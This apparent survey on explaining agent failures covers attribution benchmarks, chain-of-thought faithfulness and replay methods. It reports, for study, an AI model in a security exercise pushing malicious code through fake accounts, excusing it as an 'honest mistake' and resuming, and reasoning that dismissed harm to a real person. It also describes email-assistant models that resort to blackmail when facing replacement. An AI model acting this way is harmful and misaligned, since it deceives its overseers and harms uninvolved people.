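Failure attribution looks for the step that made a whole run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark Who&When, which covers systems of several cooperating agents and defines a decisive error by a counterfactual. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If the altered run succeeds, the error at step t is decisive.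 If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = min { t : the original run fails, and the run corrected at step t succeeds }.

Adjusting the later steps causes a difficulty. Suppose the booking agent misspells "Lyon" at step 2, corrects it at step 3, and misreads the departure time at step 8. If someone corrects the spelling and every later step, the booking succeeds, so under a literal reading of the definition, the harmless misspelling is the decisive error. If the agent itself continues after the correction, it may or may not misread the time again, so the counterfactual gives a probability of success rather than a yes or no.

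Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently for their benchmark TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which every possible continuation fails. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it pass at step 6. The decisive step is step 6 under TraceElephant's definition, because the system could still have recovered until then, but step 4 under Who&When's. Two developers using these definitions could therefore name different steps even if they agreed about everything that had happened.

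### How often judges find the labelled step

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked LLMs to find the same steps. The LLMs were best at identifying the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, with an accuracy of 53.5%. They were best at finding the step when they read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but their accuracy was only 14.2%, while random guessing would average about 11.6% across the same settings. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods tested were close to zero.

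The judges did better when they only had to be roughly right. On logs from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, the whole-log method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. Across many failures, all the methods also identified the agent that caused the most. That could help a developer decide which agent to work on, even if most individual diagnoses are wrong.

Some of the difficulty came from incomplete logs. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs, and Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. TraceElephant includes the inputs for 220 failures from three systems. For two of those systems, *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps per failure. An LLM that could search the full logs found the labelled step 30.3% of the time, compared with about 17% when it saw only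 the outputs. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy to 33.3%.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. On Magentic-One's runs, accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until the agents try to carry it out. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes "downstream contamination", in which later steps inherit an earlier mistake and look more faulty than the mistake itself.

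In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes constraints a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the violations and supporting evidence to an LLM judge. On 170 failures that the researchers had labelled by hand, across 11 kinds of task, the system improved on earlier methods of locating the critical step by 75% on average.

High scores can also come from how researchers produce the labels. One method is to plant an error in a run and keep the run if it fails, so that the researchers already know which step was wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the benchmark Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels from planted errors. But planted errors may be easy to recognise from their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies was right on 65.7% of planted failures, compared with 48.1% for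 GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 led by the same number of cases on natural failures, so the two tied overall. The planted failures also came from different kinds of task than the natural ones, which may explain part of the difference.

A method can also identify the labeled step from its position alone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their data. The same rule was close to chance on the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best rule that uses only position.

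Sometimes the log does not contain the cause. An agent's tool call passes through other software before it reaches the tool, and that software can change it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 102 failures. The reference labels attribute 56 of them to this software, but an LLM judge that read each whole log blamed the language model for 97. A developer who accepted the judge's answers would spend time correcting a model that had written the right call.

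### Failures without a decisive step

Expert readers often disagree about where a run failed. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Some of these disagreements come from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, readers may differ on whether an agent should search the web before it starts writing code.

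In and colleagues therefore rank steps by the number of experts who marked them and score LLMs against that ranking. On logs from Magentic-One, the best model scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random guessing scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated LLMs at this task by accepting only one answer. That is a fair claim about matching expert opinion, but it does not establish that the steps the experts marked caused the failures.

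*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels against the agent's own behaviour. The researchers restarted a coding agent many times from successive points in each of 47 failed runs. V(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t, and the drop at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so each step's drop is its share of the responsibility.

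Suppose the agent's chance of success is 80% at the start, 50% after step 3, 25% after step 7 and zero after step 9. Steps 3, 7 and 9 then account for 37.5%, 31.25% and 31.25% of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if a single step accounts for at least half of the loss and "erosion" if none does. This example is erosion, and naming step 3 as the cause would leave out more than 60% of the loss.

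Four LLM judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 47 logs and named the first mistake in each. Of their 188 answers, 162 named a step and 26 reported no mistake. At 66% of the named steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only seven answers named the step with the largest drop. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer flagged at most one of those runs, but the chance of success still did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from the engineer's labels.

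These measurements are noisy. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent at least 16 times on each side of a labelled step. If the agent succeeds about half the time, 16 restarts on each side would miss a real drop of 10 percentage points about a third of the time. The researchers also confirmed the position of the largest drop with 32 or more restarts on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs, so some of the judges' near misses may have been correct. But noise is unlikely to explain the 43 labels that fell after the point where the researchers had established that the agent had almost no chance left, and in those runs the judges had named a symptom of the failure.

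Restarts also depend on restoring the agent's surroundings exactly. Shen and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their candidate runs because a replay did not match the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states that appeared identical to the originals, but 9 or 20 of 24 continued differently from the live run, depending on how often tools failed at random. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed the differences.

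On τ-bench, most failures have no step that ruined the task. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and looked for the first change to the database after which the agent could no longer reach the customer's goal. They found such a change in only 66 runs (11%), with a rate of nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail tasks. In the other failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, often by handing the customer over to a human. The usual label for such a run is the step at which the agent gave up, which explains why naming the last step scores so well. But the agent may have given up because of many unproductive steps, none of which did any damage.

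An agent may also have had no realistic chance of success from the start. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it failed every time on 28 of them. They excluded these tasks because the agent had no chance of success to lose. A judge reading one of those logs can still find a first mistake. A developer who corrects it may then expect the next run to succeed, when the agent is just as likely to fail somewhere else.

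## Do an agent's own stated reasons predict what it will do?

A judge who reads a finished log has to guess why the agent acted, but an LLM agent can also give its own reasons. Suppose the traveller asked for the cheapest train to Lyon, and the agent bought a direct ticket for €90 when a €60 ticket with one change was available. The agent may have written reasoning that compares the two trains before it bought the ticket. If the traveller later asks why it bought that ticket, it will write an explanation. A developer may also ask the same model, outside the run, whether it would ever buy a more expensive ticket than the one requested.

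The reasoning is in the context when the model chooses the action, so it can affect the choice. The explanation comes too late to affect the purchase, though it stays in the context and may affect later steps. The answer to the hypothetical question is not part of the run, and the model usually gives it without a long message history in its context.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

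Researchers test whether a stated reason is faithful by changing an input and checking whether the reason mentions the change. For example, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023), which predates today's reasoning models, used this approach and found that explanations almost never mentioned the influence.

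Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models that reason at length before answering. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average across the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. They also trained a model in environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

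At these rates, a hint's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that no hint mattered. Suppose hints decide 10% of a model's answers and appear in the reasoning for a quarter of those answers. Hints then still decide 7.7% of the answers whose reasoning includes no hint.

These hints were easy to use, since a model can copy a given answer without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used clues that the models could exploit only by reasoning about them in writing, and that reasoning almost always revealed the clue. Agents probably face both situations. An agent needs written steps to work out a route with three connections, but it can prefer the first search result without any.

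*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, cannot have based both answers on the facts it cites. The paper reports this kind of pattern in 0.37% of pairs for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These figures are far lower than those from the hint tests partly because they are shares of all pairs, whereas the hint tests count only cases where the model had already followed a hint. The paired questions also miss any influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

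### How much do self-explanations help a reader?

An incomplete explanation can still have counterfactual simulatability, meaning it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. If the booking agent explains that it chose the direct train because the traveller has heavy luggage, the reader can predict what it would do if the traveller had no luggage or if the direct train cost €200.

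The reader might have guessed correctly anyway, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the gain over predictions made without the explanation as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the net share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes. Across 18 models and about 7,000 altered questions on health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of its answers that other models wrote, so some of the benefit came from information particular to that model. But between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading, and a reader with only one explanation has no easy way to tell whether it is one of them.

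Explanations can greatly improve a reader's predictions of single choices and still leave predictions of a whole run weak. Suppose a reader predicts 80% of an agent's choices correctly without explanations, and explanations remove a third of the errors, raising accuracy to about 87%. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 20 successive choices correctly rises from about 1% to 6%, even if the reader sees the correct state at every step.

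### Replaying an attack with the facts made clearer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has compared what agents state with what they do in long runs. In a July 2026 exercise, it asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In the most serious run, the model tried to add malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

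According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them, and then tried to add the malicious code again. Anyone who believed that explanation would have expected the model to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

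During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it simply lacked the facts, supplying them should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the context with a summary of the work so far, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers edited the summary and used it in two ways:

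1. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, while another program invented realistic tool results. Nothing reached the real internet.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

They first replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, with 25 resumed runs at each setting. Some clarifications removed details that the model had wrongly taken as signs of a simulation. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target, or that the attack would have consequences for real people.

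With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Those answers would have suggested that it would stop, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every resumed run, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 89%.

An instruction had much more effect than the clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, which also told the model to undo its earlier actions, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications may have had little effect partly because the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so the model received the facts together with a plan that contradicted them. Its reasoning in at least one run mentioned the contradictions. In the separate questions,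 the model only had to judge the situation.

The result also depends on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Someone who interviews a model before deploying it can therefore reach different forecasts from two questions that seem nearly equivalent.

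The timing of the question also matters. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. New evidence does not explain this change, since an LLM judge found that the tool results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in only one. The answers seem to have changed at least partly in response to what the model had already done.

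### What the reasoning left out

The models' reasoning during the attacks often didn't mention harm. In the replays, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, models often gave reasons that did not support their conclusions. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

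They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions that let it carry on with the task. One would expect a weaker model to make mistakes in both directions, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes. They suggest that training may have rewarded this reasoning when it led to completed tasks, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence on this point indirect. They also cite an earlier Anthropic analysis of a similar incident, which found that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the conduct because the model's reasoning justified it.

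### Reasons for stopping

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, each starting after permitted methods had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason stated in its reasoning when it held back, and how it behaved in the replay, where an attack was already under way.

| Model | Tried delivery in new scenarios | Main reason for holding back | Often continued in the replay |
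|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Left out of the main analysis |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | No |

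GPT-5.5's stated reason was more informative than its record. It never attempted delivery in the new scenarios, but it held back mostly because of practical barriers. A reader who saw this could have predicted that it would go further when someone else had already overcome those barriers, as it did in the replay.

The same method fails for Opus 5. In one of the new scenarios, it called such an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do" in its reasoning, but it often continued the attack in the replay. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the replay also counts preparations as continuing. Still, the principles a model states at the start of a run seem to predict poorly what it will do once its history contains a partly completed attack. XenoSpectrum's summary of the incident analyses similarly says that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but once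 an attack had begun, it almost never stopped.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the better conduct of newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the new scenarios, but much more often in the reasoning of newer Anthropic models. If recognition explains the improvement, a statement such as "this is out of scope" would poorly predict how a model behaves in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra presents a related problem, because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

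### One chain of reasoning among many

AISI's researchers ran each setting 25 times, but a developer usually has only one chain of reasoning for each action. A model picks the words of its reasoning at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same context can produce many different chains. The booking agent might mention luggage in one, punctuality in another and neither in a third, and buy the direct ticket each time. A reader who saw only the first chain would conclude that luggage decided the purchase.

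Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, estimate a sentence's effect by resampling. They keep the reasoning up to that sentence, have the model write a new sentence and continue to the end, and repeat this many times. They then compare how often the action follows the original sentence with how often it follows a sentence with a different meaning:

effect = P(action | original sentence) − P(action | different sentence).

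If the agent buys the direct ticket in 62 of 100 continuations after the luggage sentence and in 60 of 100 after other sentences, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. To narrow the margin to 5 points, a tester would need about 740 continuations in each group.

They applied the method to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and also finds compromising information about him. Some models respond with blackmail. Their reasoning often includes sentences about self-preservation, which readers naturally take as the motive, but resampling those sentences changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. A forecaster who expects a model to stop blackmailing people once its survival is no longer at stake is therefore relying on sentences that had little influence on the choice.

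Replacing a sentence once can also understate its effect, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Repeated log entries cause the same problem for removal scores. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer returns, and count the attempts. Statements of a plan were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

Many earlier experiments inserted a sentence that the researchers had written. Macar and colleagues found that, in decision-making tasks, such insertions had small and unstable effects compared with resampling many continuations and choosing one in which the model had written a similar sentence itself. The clarifications in the AISI replay were also insertions, so Mythos 5 might have responded more strongly to the same facts if it had discovered and recorded them itself, though nobody has tested this.

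The method also helps explain how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in its prompt, removed the hint, and let the model continue from different points. The hint still influenced the answer, and its influence grew as they kept more of the earlier reasoning. No sentence mentioned the hint, but many slightly favoured the hinted answer. A reader looking for one decisive reason would miss this pattern, but could detect it by comparing many chains of reasoning written with and without the hint.

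Resampling the text before one action can show how often the booking agent chooses the direct train from a given context, but it holds the situation fixed. What happens after the purchase depends on the railway's website and the traveller, so a tester also has to restart the run and let the tools respond.

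## What would an explanation of a whole run have to contain?

Restarting a run is one way to supply what an explanation of a single decision leaves out. The failures described so far suggest that an explanation of a whole run needs five things.

| The account has to include | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The states the agent itself reaches, and how often | A tree with 99% fidelity drove into a storeroom that the real robot never entered |
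| How each action changes the state | A forecaster could not tell a visitor, who steps aside, from a parked bed |
| The states in which the choice decides the run | "Always left" missed a single turning and earned nothing |
| What the agent would do on branches it did not take | People who had watched ordinary runs were right 4% of the time about an unfamiliar room |
| The conditions under which someone checked the account | An attribution made by day gave no answer about a dark corridor |

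No single method supplies all five, but researchers have at least a partial method for each.

### Recording states and what follows them

A policy graph condenses many runs into a network of states. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues build one by watching the agent, without access to its network or rewards. The user chooses a short list of facts, such as whether a robot is at a door and whether the door is lit, and each combination is one state. The graph stores how often the agent was in each state, P(s), and how often from there it took action a and arrived in state s′, P(s′, a | s). It therefore covers both the state distribution and the dynamics.

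The graph also separates uncertainty about the agent from uncertainty about its surroundings. If the hospital robot always waits behind an obstacle, and the obstacle moves away half the time, there are zero bits of uncertainty about the robot's action but one bit about the next state. Even a perfect explanation of the robot's decision could leave that bit unexplained.

To express intentions, the user proposes a desire, such as delivering to the ward. The agent's intention in a given state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire, summed over every path that does so. Suppose that at night the storeroom at cell 6 is lit 30% of the time, and that the robot turns into it half of the time when it is lit and otherwise reaches the ward. Its intention to deliver is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 at cell 5, and 1 at cell 7, past the storeroom. The user also sets a commitment threshold,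 and the graph includes only intentions that meet it. A threshold of 0.9 therefore leaves cell 5 unexplained. Lowering it to 0.8 covers cell 5, but the forecast made there that the robot will deliver is wrong 15% of the time.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In one state, the graph gave a value of 0.82 for an agent's intention to deliver, along with a route: pick up the soup, go right, go down, hand it over. This route is the most promising one, but not necessarily the most likely. A second procedure samples routes at random and includes the failures, so it is better for forecasting. In another kitchen, the graph could not explain one agent's behaviour because the agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the three desires the researchers had proposed.

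Their measure of reliability is the average intention over all the states where the graph attributes one. But it uses the graph's probabilities, which are calculated as if the next step depended only on the current state in the graph. Suppose the train-booking agent chooses the cheapest train in 60% of runs and always pays for the train it chose. If every choice leads to the same "payment page" state, the graph gives a 60% chance of buying the cheapest train even after the agent has chosen it, when the true chance is 100%. A graph of an LLM agent has to leave out most of the context, so this problem is likely to be common. Counting how often the agent fulfils the attributed intentions in new runs would reveal it.

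### Consequences as reasons

A policy graph shows what usually follows an action, but not whether the agent chose the action because of what follows. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which an analyst can change one quantity and recompute the others. The equations represent the calculation that produces the policy, including the rewards, the values of later states and the probability that each action leads to each state. Roughly, a set of these quantities caused a choice if changing all of them could have changed the choice but changing only some of them could not.

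Suppose the robot plans its route with such a calculation and waits behind an obstacle. If lowering the probability that the obstacle will move from 0.9 to zero makes the robot choose another action, that probability is part of the cause, which the attribution "next cell occupied" left out. The method is exact for tasks with a limited number of steps, but it needs the rewards and transition probabilities as explicit numbers. A planner has these, but a trained network usually doesn't. The method still explains only one action at a time. In a user study, people significantly preferred these explanations to those from simpler methods, but that preference doesn't show that they could predict the agent any better.

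### The outcome the agent expected

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that you cannot in general tell from an agent's Q-function which future the agent is aiming for. In their example, an agent first moves up or down. From either place, one of its two next moves earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, whichever route the agent expects to take. The same ambiguity can arise in any task with several equally good policies.

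This argument is narrower than the paper's conclusion that no after-the-fact method could produce such explanations. It concerns only the values. Someone who also knows the dynamics and can query the agent can simulate its route, but a simulation shows what the agent does, which may differ from what it learned to expect.

Yau and colleagues therefore record the expectation during training. Their belief map, H(s,a), holds the number of future visits the agent expects to make to every combination of state and action. Each time the agent updates Q, it updates H in the same way:

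H(sₜ,aₜ) ← H(sₜ,aₜ) + α[1(sₜ,aₜ) + γH(sₜ₊₁,a*) − H(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ reduces the weight of later visits, 1(sₜ,aₜ) counts the current visit, and a* is the action with the highest estimate in the next state. If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the products gives exactly Q at every stage of training. For example, a value of 0.9 might consist of 0.9 expected arrivals at the ward, with a reward of 1 each, and 0.1 at the storeroom, with no reward.

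In blackjack, the researchers compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped drawing cards too early. The second agent's map showed that it stopped early because it overestimated its risk of going over 21. Someone watching it play would have seen that it was cautious, but not why. In a pole-balancing task, the map was much more spread out than the agent's actual path, because the agent saw its starting position only roughly. Anyone using the map to predict the path would have been too uncertain.

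The map also loses the order of events. In a taxi game, the outward and return journeys overlapped on the map until the taxi was under way. The exact match with Q no longer holds for deep networks, which start from random values. Nobody can add the map to an agent after training. Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that the maps agreed with the agents' estimates, but did not test whether the maps help people predict what an agent will do.

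An expected outcome may be intended or a side effect, and a forecast has to include both kinds. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose the robot drives to the ward to make a delivery and delays a visitor on the way. Waiting would be as good as driving if it also guaranteed the delivery, so the robot intended the delivery. Guaranteeing the visitor's delay would not make waiting any better, so the delay was a side effect.

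### Finding the steps that decide the result

HIGHLIGHTS picks critical states using the agent's own value estimates, which can be wrong. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the rewards the agent actually earns. It trains a second network, the mask, that in each state either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. The mask learns to replace many actions while keeping the agent's total reward as close as possible to its original level. The critical states are those where the mask keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these are the moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, since the agent can move at random without harm while the ball flies away.

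To check the marked steps, the researchers replayed a game up to the most critical stretch, forced random actions throughout it, and let the agent finish. The more the reward changes, the better the method has located what matters. Across 500 games for each agent, in ten different environments, StateMask scored higher than three earlier methods. The same group's follow-up, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, gives the score as

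log(d/d_max) − log(l/L),

where d is the average change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the run. If a stretch covering 10% of a run accounts for half of the possible loss, the score is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. Zero means that the share of the loss is no larger than the share of the run.

StateMask's advantage varied from game to game. The researchers attacked agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, attacks at StateMask's steps cut the win rate by 85 percentage points, while attacks at steps chosen by a method based on value estimates cut it by 0.4. In Connect 4, the cuts were 35 points for StateMask and 33 for the best earlier method. The follow-up compared restarting an agent's training partly from marked steps with restarting it partly from randomly chosen ones. In a driving simulator,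 the final scores were 17.0 with marked steps and 11.7 with random ones. For a simulated hopping robot, they were 3,664 and 3,649, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated trainings.

The check is much stronger than a reader's opinion, but it measures only one kind of importance. A fork between two routes that earn the same reward will seem unimportant, even though it decides where the agent goes. If only one of ten actions is fatal, a random action will rarely reveal the danger. The StateMask paper adds that the method may miss good and bad steps whose effects cancel out, and that it needs a simulator where random actions do no damage. In the paper's user study, most of the 41 participants chose StateMask's explanation as the best match for their intuition, but none of them had to make predictions.

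### Restarting an LLM agent from chosen points

A developer can measure the effect of a step in an LLM agent's run by restarting the agent on either side of it:

1. Save everything the agent depends on just before the step, including its context, files and databases.
2. Restore a copy, let the agent continue to the end with working tools, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Repeat this many times, since the agent's choices vary.
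4. Do the same from just after the step, and compare the two success rates.

Likelihood-based scores concern only the action that the agent took, but these continuations include whatever it does instead, and what follows from that.

Suppose the train-booking agent failed in a run of 50 steps. From just before step 20, 80 of 100 continuations book the right train. From just after it, 35 do. The 95% confidence intervals are 71% to 87% before the step and 26% to 45% after it, and the estimated drop is

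0.80 − 0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.45 ± 0.12,

or between 33 and 57 percentage points. Step 20 did serious damage, but the cause may have been the agent's search or an outdated timetable that the website returned. A third restart point, between the tool call and its result, would separate the two.

Testing all 50 steps takes only one set of 100 continuations per step, run from the start of that step, because the point after one step is also the point before the next. If every continuation ends at step 50, the total is 100 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 127,500 steps, or 2,550 times the length of the original run. At one cent per step, the run cost 50 cents and explaining it would cost $1,275. The developer could test every tenth step first and then test each step in the worst stretch. If that stretch is steps 11 to 20, the total falls to 46,500 steps, but the developer would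 miss a loss that the agent recovered within a single stretch.

Even the full test can miss gradual failures. When success rates are near 50%, the margin of error on each drop is about 14 points, so a run that loses 2 points at each of 40 steps would seem to contain no harmful step. Stopping hopeless continuations early would free compute to run more of them and narrow that margin. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this during training by predicting a run's outcome from its opening steps. In an explanation, any error in the predictor would carry over into the estimated drops.

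What the restarts are compared with also matters. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) analyses an artificial agent with four steps. Step 2 looks something up and is right half of the time. Step 4 acts, following the lookup 90% of the time. Steps 1 and 3 do nothing. A right lookup and a right action each earn half a point, and both were right in the run being explained. The last column of the table is calculated from the same probabilities using the before-and-after comparison.

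| Step | Points lost by restarting just before it, compared with the actual run | Change in expected points from before to after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (does nothing) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (lookup) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 (does nothing) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Restarting before step 1 also repeats the lookup, so a step that does nothing seems as important as the one that decided the result. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore picks the latest step at which restarting still makes a measurable difference, which was step 4 in all 60 simulated runs of this agent. When Mahale instead kept all the later random draws unchanged, step 2 had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. A developer has to report which method they used, because the first finds where the result became fixed and the second finds which step made the difference.

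A step can be harmful even if its measured effect is zero. If the agent always takes the same action at some point, its chances of success are the same before and after, even if that action ruins every run. To test the action's effect, the developer has to change something in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's ten results and lets the agent continue from there. But Macar and colleagues found that handwritten edits can understate an effect.

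The same researchers also used a less compute-intensive method for questions about an agent's general habits. They had a model judge job applicants, collected 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a CV, and restarted the model only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. A developer could do the same with types of step, such as reading reviews before booking, but the averages would not explain any particular run.

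### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting requires the developer to restore the agent's environment as well as the agent. That is possible with a test copy of a database, but not with an email the agent has sent or a railway's website whose fares have changed since the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects, and both it and Mahale's analysis tested their estimates only on artificial cases with known answers. Shen and colleagues' restarts of coding agents are better evidence that the approach works in practice, although not every run replayed correctly.

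One option is to replay the tools' recorded outputs, but this works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Another is to simulate the tools, but then the simulator's errors affect the forecast, and the agent may distinguish the simulated tools from real ones, as GPT-6 Astra often did in the AISI scenarios.

A third option is to stop each continuation just before the irreversible call. If 35 of 100 continuations try to pay for the wrong train, the developer has measured that risk without buying a ticket. The developer still doesn't know what would happen after the payment, such as whether the agent would notice the mistake and ask for a refund. This gap is serious because irreversible actions often determine a run's outcome.

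### How far the account holds

An explanation of a whole run should also show when the agent has left the conditions it covers. The maker of a policy graph can help check this by counting how many states in new runs are missing from the graph. If 2% are missing by day and 40% at night, the graph is a poor guide to what the agent does at night. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using the most similar known state when one is missing, though this is less reliable. A low count is reassuring only if the facts chosen to describe each state include what has changed. A graph that does not record lighting will treat a dark corridor and a bright one as the same state, so a change in lighting will not raise the count.

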